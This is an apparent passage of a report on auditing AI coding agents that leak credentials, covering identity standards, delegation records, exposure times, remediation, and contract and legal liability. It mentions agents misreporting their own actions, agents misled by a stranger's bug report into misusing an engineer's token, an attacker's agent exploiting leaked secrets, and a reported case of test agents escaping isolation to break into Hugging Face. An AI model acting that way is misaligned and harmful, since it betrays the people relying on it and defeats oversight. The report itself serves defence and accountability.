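It also matters who writes the log, because an agent can misreport its own actions. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) therefore proposes that each party keep its own record. The user's side records the request, the agent's side records the agent's actions and any work it passes on, and the outside service records what it received. A shared identifier links the three records. The paper's sample entry for a calendar appointment lists the agent as the actor, the user as the person it acted for,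 the permission in force, when that permission expires and a pointer to the original request.

GitHub already does part of this for its Copilot agent. *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes how each of the agent's commits lists Copilot as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, with a permanent link to the session's log. A similar link in Claude's commits might have shown whether a person had asked Claude to include the approval files that Apiiro found.

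Large companies that use GitHub can also search an audit log of agents' actions. Each entry marks the actor as an agent and records the person who initiated the event, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*. Entries from an agent session also include the session's identifier. But this works only when GitHub can recognise the agent. If another vendor's agent used an engineer's personal token, its actions would normally look like the engineer's.

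The search covers only the last 180 days. If a company discovered a leaked approval file after 217 days, the median in Apiiro's study, it would have no agent records from the first 37 days unless it had saved them elsewhere.

### NIST's project on agent identity

In the February 2026 concept paper mentioned earlier, Booth and colleagues propose a project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. It has five areas of interest:

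- **Identification:** access systems should be able to distinguish agents from people.
- **Authorization:** an agent's identity should help determine what it may do.
- **Delegation:** each agent should have a link to the user whose authority it is using.
- **Logging:** each action should have a link to the agent that took it.
- **Data flows:** the organisation should track where prompts and other inputs came from.

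The fifth area is easy to overlook, but only it would lead investigators to the stranger's bug report. With just the other four, they would see that the agent acted with the engineer's authority and could wrongly blame the engineer.

NIST wants to adapt standards that companies already use instead of inventing new ones:

| Standard | What it does | How it could help in the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
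| OAuth | Issues tokens for limited access | The agent gets a token for one repository, not everything the engineer can reach |
| OpenID Connect | Conveys who has logged in and what they agreed to | The company can check that the engineer authorised the agent |
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program a cryptographic identity | The agent can prove which program it is without borrowing a person's login |
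| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | The company can remove the agent's accounts when the engineer leaves |
| Next Generation Access Control | Applies detailed access rules that can change after an event | The agent could lose its code-push access after reading a stranger's text |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects agents to tools and data, using OAuth for access | The agent's tools can all apply the same access rules |

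The paper lists AI agents in automated deployment pipelines as one of three possible use cases, so the project could apply directly to such credential leaks. It would start with agents inside companies, where one organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses. At first, it would not cover outside agents from untrusted sources. Volunteer projects would therefore get less help from it, although they could use the same standards.

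On 27 August 2026, NIST published a blog post, *Back to the Future*, drawing on public comments about the concept paper. In it, NIST warns that people now commonly share their own credentials with agents. It treats this as a new form of password sharing, which security staff have opposed for decades because it hides who did what. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates them.

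According to the post, a key is also poor evidence of identity, because anyone who holds an ordinary key or "bearer" token can use it. A log can correctly list the key without showing who used it. NIST points to a standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a second, private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

Asking a person to approve each action puts a human decision in the log, but the person may have barely considered it. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking. Investigators should check what the request displayed and how many others the person received that day before they treat an approval as informed consent.

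The project is still at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk scheduled for 10 November, reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as "planned". On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and a second blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on 27 October. Teams can already use OAuth and SPIFFE, but they don't yet have the worked examples that NIST intends to build.

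### When agents pass work to other agents

Tracing an action becomes harder when several agents are involved. Suppose the engineer's agent writes a fix and passes it to a testing agent, which asks a contractor's release agent to publish it. The package registry's records identify only the release agent. To trace the fix to the engineer, an investigator needs records from the registry, the contractor and the payroll company, and some way to match them.

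Even the first question, which agent acted, has more than one answer. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, distinguishes a piece of software from one running copy of it. If a log entry lists only "Claude Code", investigators can't tell from it which of the company's many sessions pushed the change. Flanagan also points out that knowing which software made a request helps very little in determining whether it had permission.

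Token exchange, a part of OAuth since January 2020, is a partial solution. It lets one token identify both the person who delegated the authority and the agent using it. Each further agent can be added to the chain, though Darinor believes most agent software has never adopted the method. The chain also breaks easily when a step uses an API key or a browser cookie instead of OAuth. The engineer Kieran Sweeney asked for guidance on such steps in a reply to Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal. If the testing agent calls the release agent with a shared key, the contractor may see only the key, with no link to the engineer at the start of the chain.

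Authority can also grow as it passes between agents. Each agent should be able to pass on only part of its own access, so that a testing agent with read access can't give the release agent permission to write. But the IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that often only the token issuer's policy enforces this limit. The contractor can't verify it from the token alone. Permissions may also change during the task, for example when someone approves an extra step. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose recording every such change so that an investigator could reconstruct what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

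In the paper's example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. The request passes through a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the traveller doesn't know whom to ask for a refund. The payroll company would have the same difficulty if the contractor's agent published a harmful release.

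Linked records would not settle every case. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what it received, or if all the operators collude. The design also raises a privacy problem, because an identifier that follows a task through several companies can reveal a lot about the person who started it. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent books a flight to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. This matters less inside one company's pipeline, where staff already expect the company to record changes to its code, but a contractor doesn't need to know which employee started the task. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier when a task leaves an organisation.

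There is no agreed standard for this yet. On 6 July 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, declined a request for a session on tracing agents' delegation, according to the history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). It held one later in the year at its San Francisco meeting, but the agenda shows participants were still discussing what a working group should cover.

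Engineers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta and two other companies wrote an exploratory draft that addresses part of the problem. Campbell's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) would give each agent an identifier that is never reused. The draft doesn't represent their employers' plans, and it doesn't cover agents that act on behalf of a user, such as the payroll engineer's. In the meantime, a team can give each agent its own credential and put the same task number in every log. This lets the team follow a task from one agent to the next, but it doesn't prove anything to an outsider.

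### Logs that contain secrets

A log detailed enough to explain a leak can cause another one, because the instructions, tool calls and results it records may each contain secrets.

Exporting a log increases this risk. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes how companies can send Copilot's prompts, responses and tool calls to an outside log system. This would help a company that needs records older than 180 days. But it also copies any secret in those prompts to a second system, which different people can read and the company must also clean after a leak.

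Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend that widely shared records contain only a hash of sensitive material, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. Someone with access to the full text can later confirm that it matches the hash, while everyone else learns almost nothing. The full text stays in a more restricted place, and the company can encrypt it so that only a particular auditor can read it. A hash of a password by itself is less safe, because an attacker can hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match, so the log should refer to a credential by its name or number instead.

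If the company deletes every tool call that contained a password, it may delete the evidence of how the password leaked. It is better to replace the password with a fixed label, such as "payroll database password", each time it appears. Investigators can then see where the password went without being able to use it.

### How long a leaked credential works

A leaked credential is usable until it expires or someone revokes it. The exposure is the time from the leak until then.

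Suppose the labelling agent's repository token leaks four minutes into a ten-minute job. The token stops working when the job ends, so a thief has at most six minutes to use it, even if the maintainers never notice the leak. Now suppose a key valid for 365 days leaks on day 100, and the team revokes it three days later, which is not unusually slow. The key is exposed for those three days, 720 times as long as the job token, and would have worked for 265 days if the team had not revoked it.

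A thief also needs time to find the credential and start using it. The table shows how much usable time would remain if that took five minutes or three hours.

| Credential | Total exposure | Time left if the thief needs 5 minutes | Time left if the thief needs 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job token, leaked 6 minutes before the job ends | 6 minutes | 1 minute | None |
| Year-long key, revoked after 1 hour | 1 hour | 55 minutes | None |
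| Year-long key, revoked after 3 days | 72 hours | 71 hours 55 minutes | 69 hours |
| Year-long key, leaked on day 100 and never revoked | 265 days | Almost 265 days | Almost 265 days |

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), which GitGuardian sponsored and its employee Dwayne McDaniel wrote, describes an attack that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026. An attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked secret, and used it to sign in to a company's cloud account. It began taking data from the account's key store five minutes after the search started. Some of its requests failed because of a technical error, which the agent corrected in about 28 seconds without human help. The article also cites an FBI alert about the same attack software, which reported that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

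Neither figure measures the time from a leak to its discovery. The secret in Microsoft's case might have been public for months before the agent began its search. The five minutes show how fast an attack can move once someone is looking, so a team can't count on having a day to respond. GitGuardian sells tools for finding and replacing leaked secrets, so it has a reason to emphasise speed, but the two timings come from Microsoft and the FBI.

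Many owners take far longer than three days. GitGuardian reports that most of the leaked secrets it had confirmed in 2022 still worked in January 2026, at least three years later.

Exposure begins when the key leaks. If the team in the example took 200 days to discover the leaked key and then revoked it within an hour, the exposure would be 200 days and one hour. For long-lived keys, finding leaks sooner can therefore reduce exposure more than responding faster. An expiry date also limits exposure, even if nobody finds the leak.

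The team has to check what happened even after a six-minute exposure, because a malicious change would stay in the code after the job token expired.

### Repairing the damage

Repair has six steps, and no single party can carry out all of them.

| Step | Who can do it | In the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Revoke the credential | Only its owner or the service that issued it | The company disables the database password, and the engineer cancels the GitHub token |
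| 2. Replace it | Only whoever runs the systems that need it | The company gives a new password to its payroll software |
| 3. Check for misuse | Only the service that accepted the credential has the full records, though its customer can often read them | The company searches the database's records, and GitHub's for changes made with the token |
| 4. Undo unauthorised code changes | Only people with write access to the repository | The company's engineers reverse the agent's change and look for others |
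| 5. Remove remaining copies | Only whoever controls each copy | The company cleans its own repository and logs, and asks others to delete their copies |
| 6. Notify those affected | Only the organisation that knows who they are | The company tells the customers whose records were in the database |

Revocation comes first because every other step takes longer, and the thief can keep using the stolen credential in the meantime. The engineer's token is not known to have leaked, but the agent misused it, and the company can't yet be sure that the agent didn't also reveal it. Revoking the token will also interrupt the engineer's own work.

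The first two steps sometimes need to be swapped. Disabling the database password stops the payroll software until it has the new one. If only a few colleagues could have seen the old password, the company might reasonably install the replacement first to avoid an interruption on payday. If the password was in a public repository, an attacker may be able to use it within minutes, so the company should usually disable it first and accept the interruption. Either way, the workflow team has to fix the cause before giving the agent a new credential, or the agent could leak that one the same way.

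To check for misuse, the company compares the service's records with the activity it expected. The records for Microsoft's cloud key store, for example, include the time of each request, the identity behind it and the internet address it came from. A request from an unfamiliar address at 3 a.m. would be suspicious. A familiar address is less reassuring if an agent was involved, because a misled agent works from the company's own runner. The company should also look for new accounts, keys or workflows, which a thief may have created to keep access after losing the original credential.

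If the records don't go back as far as the leak, the company should tell its customers only that it found no sign of misuse, not that nobody used the password.

Engineers can safely undo code changes only after the thief has lost access, because otherwise the thief could push the changes again. They should compare the code with a version from before the leak. They should also check stored build files, version labels and published releases, because fixing the main code wouldn't repair those. The package registry may be able to withdraw a harmful release, but people who have installed it need to remove it from their machines.

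Removing copies of the credential can wait until it no longer works, and investigators should save any evidence they need in a secure place before anyone removes the copies. The company can't delete copies that others made of its repository, so it should rely on revocation for protection and treat removal as cleanup.

Notification shouldn't wait for the other steps to finish, even though it appears last in the table. If users may be installing a harmful release, the maintainers should warn them within the hour and send details later. Legal deadlines may also require a company to report before it knows everything. If a flaw in the agent software caused the leak, the payroll company can warn its own customers but doesn't know who else uses the product. Only the tool vendor can reach those other teams, whose keys may have leaked the same way.

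## Who is liable under contract and law?

When a flaw in a vendor's agent software exposes a company's credentials, their contract largely determines how much of the loss the company can recover from the vendor. People outside the contract, such as those whose data is stolen, have to rely on legislation and negligence law.

### What the vendors' terms promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use of its models and related tools, the customer is "responsible for all activity under its account". The clause makes no exception for activity caused by a stranger or a flaw. The customer must also decide whether the model's output needs human review before use.

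OpenAI's Services Agreement has a similar account clause. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also make users responsible for the actions an agent takes on their behalf and for overseeing it appropriately. These terms override the main agreement if the two conflict. The clause on responsibility for agents applies to OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, and "related agentic features". OpenAI doesn't define those features, so it is unclear whether they include Codex running in a pipeline, though the account clause probably covers that use.

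The GitHub terms that apply depend on what the customer bought and when. *Customer Terms* lists separate documents for GitHub's enterprise products and its AI services, and older terms still govern Copilot business licences from before 5 March 2026. GitHub's general terms make users responsible for activity under their accounts.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about the product | None ("as is") | It will match its documentation in all material respects | None for Copilot ("as is") |
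| Losses the vendor won't pay for | Indirect losses, including lost profits, business and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits, with some exceptions | For Copilot, indirect losses, lost profits and lost data |
| Most the vendor will pay | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Depends on the customer's agreement |
| Outsiders' claims the vendor will cover | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only | Depends on the customer's agreement |

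The Copilot entries come from Terms.Law's legal commentary *Can a Copilot suggestion put GPL code into my proprietary project?* The OpenAI entries come from the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from the automated terms tracker ConductAtlas, quotes a January 2026 version with the same exclusion of indirect losses and also reports a 12-month cap.

OpenAI's contractual promise about its documentation could matter after a leak. Anthropic's documentation once wrongly stated that GitHub Apps couldn't start Anthropic's action by default. If OpenAI had made that mistake in its official documentation, customers could have argued that it had broken the contract. Anthropic's customers would need another basis for a claim, such as misrepresentation.

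Terms for previews are usually worse for customers. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limits the company's liability for beta services to $1,000 or the previous year's fees, whichever is less. OpenAI's agreement excludes liability for beta services entirely. But GitHub now protects its largest customers against third-party claims over previews, without the usual cap, according to its *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025). Such protection normally concerns intellectual property, so it probably wouldn't help with a stolen key.

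### A stolen publishing key

Suppose the payroll company also publishes a code library that its customers use to send it staff records. A flaw in the vendor's agent software lets an attacker steal the publishing key from the runner and release a harmful version of the library. The company loses $200,000, and it has paid the vendor $24,000 over the past year.

| Loss | Amount | Could the company recover it from the vendor? |
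|---|---|---|
| Investigating the theft and replacing credentials | $15,000 | Perhaps, as a direct loss |
| Sales lost while customers stay away | $60,000 | Probably not, because the terms exclude lost business |
| Claims from customers who installed the release | $125,000 | Disputed, because the vendor would call these losses indirect |

Under its terms, Anthropic promises almost nothing about how its software will work, so the company would probably have to argue negligence. The liability cap covers negligence too, even if Anthropic could have foreseen the loss. If the company won on every point, it would receive $24,000, or 12% of what it lost.

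Under OpenAI's terms, the company might be able to show that the product didn't match its documentation. It could also claim indirect losses if OpenAI had broken its promises on security or confidentiality. But the $24,000 cap would still apply unless the company proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Gross negligence would be hard to prove against a vendor that repaired the flaw within days of learning about it.

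Neither vendor would have to defend the company against its customers' claims, since those claims don't concern intellectual property. The company might have to defend its vendor instead. Anthropic's customers agree to cover outsiders' claims related to their "inputs", which are whatever they submit to the service. If a workflow passes a stranger's bug report to the model, Anthropic could argue that the report is the customer's input. The customer's promise has no cap, but it doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's breach of the contract or violation of law.

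A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap for security failures. The payroll company probably can't, so it should avoid promising its own customers much more than it could recover or afford.

### What a cap can't limit

California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe, and it restricts clauses that limit liability. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code prevents a party from using a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the section also bars caps on damages for wilful injury. The court had earlier refused to enforce an advance release from liability for gross negligence in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007). However, a cap on damages for ordinary negligence will usually stand if two businesses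 agreed to it.

A liability cap also binds only the parties to the contract. Someone whose salary details leak has never agreed to Anthropic's terms, so those terms can't limit their claim.

Anthropic and OpenAI require most disputes to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Customers may therefore have argued with vendors over leaked keys without leaving a public record.

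### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for manufacturers of software and connected devices. Most of them start on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must report the vulnerability and tell the affected users. Downloadable software that a vendor supplies commercially, such as Claude Code, would probably count as a product.

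A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without permission. Researchers found most of the vendor flaws described earlier through testing, so Article 14 would not have required the vendors to report them, even if it had been in force.

The duties that start in 2027 would change more. Manufacturers will have to supply products with secure default settings and publish information about a vulnerability after releasing a fix. They could then no longer routinely fix flaws without disclosing them, although the Act allows them to delay publication in justified cases.

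The payroll company may also be a manufacturer, because it supplies a library as part of its business. Article 14 covers severe incidents too, including those that could introduce malicious code into a product. Someone with a stolen publishing key could introduce such code, so the company might have to send its own report within 24 hours, even though the vendor's flaw caused the theft. Volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity don't have a manufacturer's duties.

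The Act leaves enforcement to public authorities and doesn't set up a system of compensation.

### Who can claim for a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to pay for damage caused by a defective product, even if nobody proves they were careless. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

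But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work doesn't count, nor does data used for professional purposes. The payroll company could therefore recover none of its $200,000 this way. According to the Directive's introductory text, purely financial loss or a breach of privacy doesn't by itself create liability.

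Suppose instead that a defect in an agent tool lets a thief steal a hobbyist's key and wipe the family photos stored with it. The hobbyist could claim compensation from the manufacturer. The thief's involvement wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owed, and the manufacturer couldn't rely on a contract term that excludes liability.

### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a leak only if the leak affects personal data. Leaking a password to a payroll database does, but leaking a publishing key alone usually doesn't. The GDPR distinguishes a "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, from a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A payroll company is usually a processor for the employers it serves. If it sends staff records to a model, the company that runs the model is normally a further processor.

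Article 32 requires controllers and processors to provide security appropriate to the risk. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* turns this into a promise of "reasonable and appropriate" security measures. A company would have trouble showing that it met this standard if it left a working database password accessible to an agent that can read strangers' text and post in public.

People whose data has leaked can claim compensation for financial loss and for distress. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. If several companies share responsibility for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, without working out whether the employer, the payroll company or the vendor was most at fault. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others.

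In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear that stolen data will be misused can count as damage. It also held that a breach doesn't by itself prove inadequate security, but that the controller has to prove its security was adequate. Good records of an agent's permissions are therefore useful in court as well as in the investigation.

### Reporting deadlines

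A single leak can start several clocks.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | An actively exploited vulnerability | Early warning to authorities within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | A severe incident affecting the product's security | The same first two deadlines, with a final report a month after the fuller notice |
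| GDPR, Article 33 | Processor, to the controller | A personal data breach | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller, to the authority | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Within 72 hours where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller, to the people affected | A breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
| California Civil Code, section 1798.82 | Business that owns or licenses the data, to California residents | An unauthorised person acquires certain unencrypted personal information | Within 30 days of discovery, with limited exceptions |

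The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline may change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 extending it to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. The payroll company's contracts may set shorter deadlines than the law.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the "provider", which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the "deployer", which uses the system in its work. For Claude Code, these would be Anthropic and the payroll company. This distinction resembles the one between tool vendor and workflow team, but it does little to settle who is liable for leaked keys.

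The Act's detailed duties on providers and deployers mostly apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems for human oversight and protect them against attack, and deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. An agent that labels bug reports wouldn't normally be high-risk, so the Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk duties has little effect on it.

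Article 53 is more relevant. Since August 2025, it has required developers that bring a new general-purpose model to the EU market to give companies building AI systems on that model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. This partly fills the gap that the OWASP and NIST frameworks leave for model developers. A tool vendor using another company's model is entitled to this information, but a workflow team that only uses the finished agent is not. Article 53 also doesn't specifically require figures on leaked credentials.

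The AI Act doesn't create a claim for compensation either. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Negligence and purely financial loss

The United States has no equivalent federal law on AI liability, so a claim over a leaked key would usually depend on state law. To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant had a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused harm as a result. In the publishing-key example, a customer might argue that the payroll company shouldn't have left the key on the labelling agent's runner. The company would reply that the vendor's flaw was hidden. A court could accept both arguments and divide the fault between the company and the vendor.

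The kind of loss is often a bigger obstacle, because in many states a claimant generally can't recover purely financial losses through negligence. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a huge leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood and local businesses lost customers. The businesses couldn't recover their lost income because the leak hadn't injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property.

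A business that stopped work for a week because of a harmful library release could be in the same position. It might avoid the rule by proving a special relationship with the publisher, or by arguing that corrupted files are damaged property, though courts have disagreed on that point. If the business has a contract with the publisher, *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022) is another obstacle, because the California Supreme Court held there that a party generally can't use negligence to recover financial losses from a breach of contract.

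The rule exists because one bad release of a popular library might interrupt work at thousands of companies, and a volunteer or small publisher could never pay for all the losses. But those who could have prevented the leak may pay for very little of the damage.

### AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the harm someone alleges. The model developer, the tool vendor and the workflow team therefore could not escape liability by arguing that the agent posted the key autonomously.

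AB 316 doesn't make defendants automatically liable. They can still dispute that they caused the harm, argue that they couldn't have foreseen it, or blame another person or company. The court would then weigh what people did and knew, rather than whether a program can be at fault.

### When a voluntary framework becomes evidence

A court can use the NIST and OWASP frameworks to decide what reasonable care required. A claimant might show that, before the leak, OWASP had warned about agents with too much access, which would make it harder for a company to call the leak unforeseeable. A defendant might show that it had followed NIST's advice on access and monitoring.

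Such evidence doesn't decide a case by itself. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm. They had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and neither did most other tugs. A US appeals court still held the tugs' owners liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Likewise, a workflow team can't defend a dangerous permission just by proving that other teams grant it.

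Some US states limit the liability of companies that follow a security framework. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies sued over a breach of personal information a defence to certain claims if they maintained a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Texas passed a narrower law in 2025 that protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages if they meet requirements suited to their size.

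Neither law names OWASP's list for agents. Both concern personal information, so they might help the payroll company after a database leak but not after the theft of only a publishing key. A company would also have to prove what it did in practice. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pointed out in 2016 that there is no such thing as "complying" with NIST's framework.

No published decision appears to use either framework to judge a company over a credential leaked by an AI agent. For now, the way courts treat other industry standards is a reasonable basis for predicting what role the frameworks would play in such a case.

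### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit filed in November 2026 will test some of these ideas, though on unusual facts. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

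California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack and learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

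The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This fits the approach of AB 316 because it focuses on the company's decisions about testing and supervision. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his claim that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

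*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

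The case is at an early stage, and Bonta's claims are still allegations. A week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported his comments but no new step in court.

Even a clear ruling might settle little about liability in customers' workflows. OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and controlled the testing environment, so no separate workflow team could share the blame. A public nuisance claim also concerns danger to the community, whereas a company with a stolen key wants compensation for its own loss. The allegation of misleading safety promises could matter more to customers. If the court decides how accurate such promises must be, customers could use its reasoning against a vendor whose documentation describes a protection that doesn't work.

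### No ruling on an agent's leak so far

As of early December 2026, no public ruling or settlement appears to decide who must pay when an AI agent leaks a credential. The nearest cases involve ordinary data breaches. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) describes a user who sued both OpenAI and its supplier Mixpanel after hackers took users' names, email addresses and other details. The suit alleges that both companies broke a duty to protect the data, and shows how victims can sue a company and its supplier together.

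The FTC's case against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, is closer to a pipeline leak. The FTC alleged that Drizly had kept login credentials on GitHub without basic protections. In 2020, a hacker used an executive's GitHub account to get those credentials, and then used them to access the data of about 2.5 million customers. The final order of January 2023 required Drizly to improve its security and also bound its chief executive personally. Because the order was a settlement, it doesn't bind courts, but it suggests that US regulators would look first at the company that left credentials exposed, and perhaps at the manager who allowed it.

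Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks, though apparently not with a clause specific to credentials that agents leak. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they would rarely have paid for a stolen key even without the exclusions. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion that could apply to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

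A separate cyber policy is more likely to cover a leak, but some pay only after "unauthorised access" to a system. An agent that posts a key in a public log by mistake is authorised to use the runner, so the insurer might refuse to pay for replacing the key unless a thief has used it.
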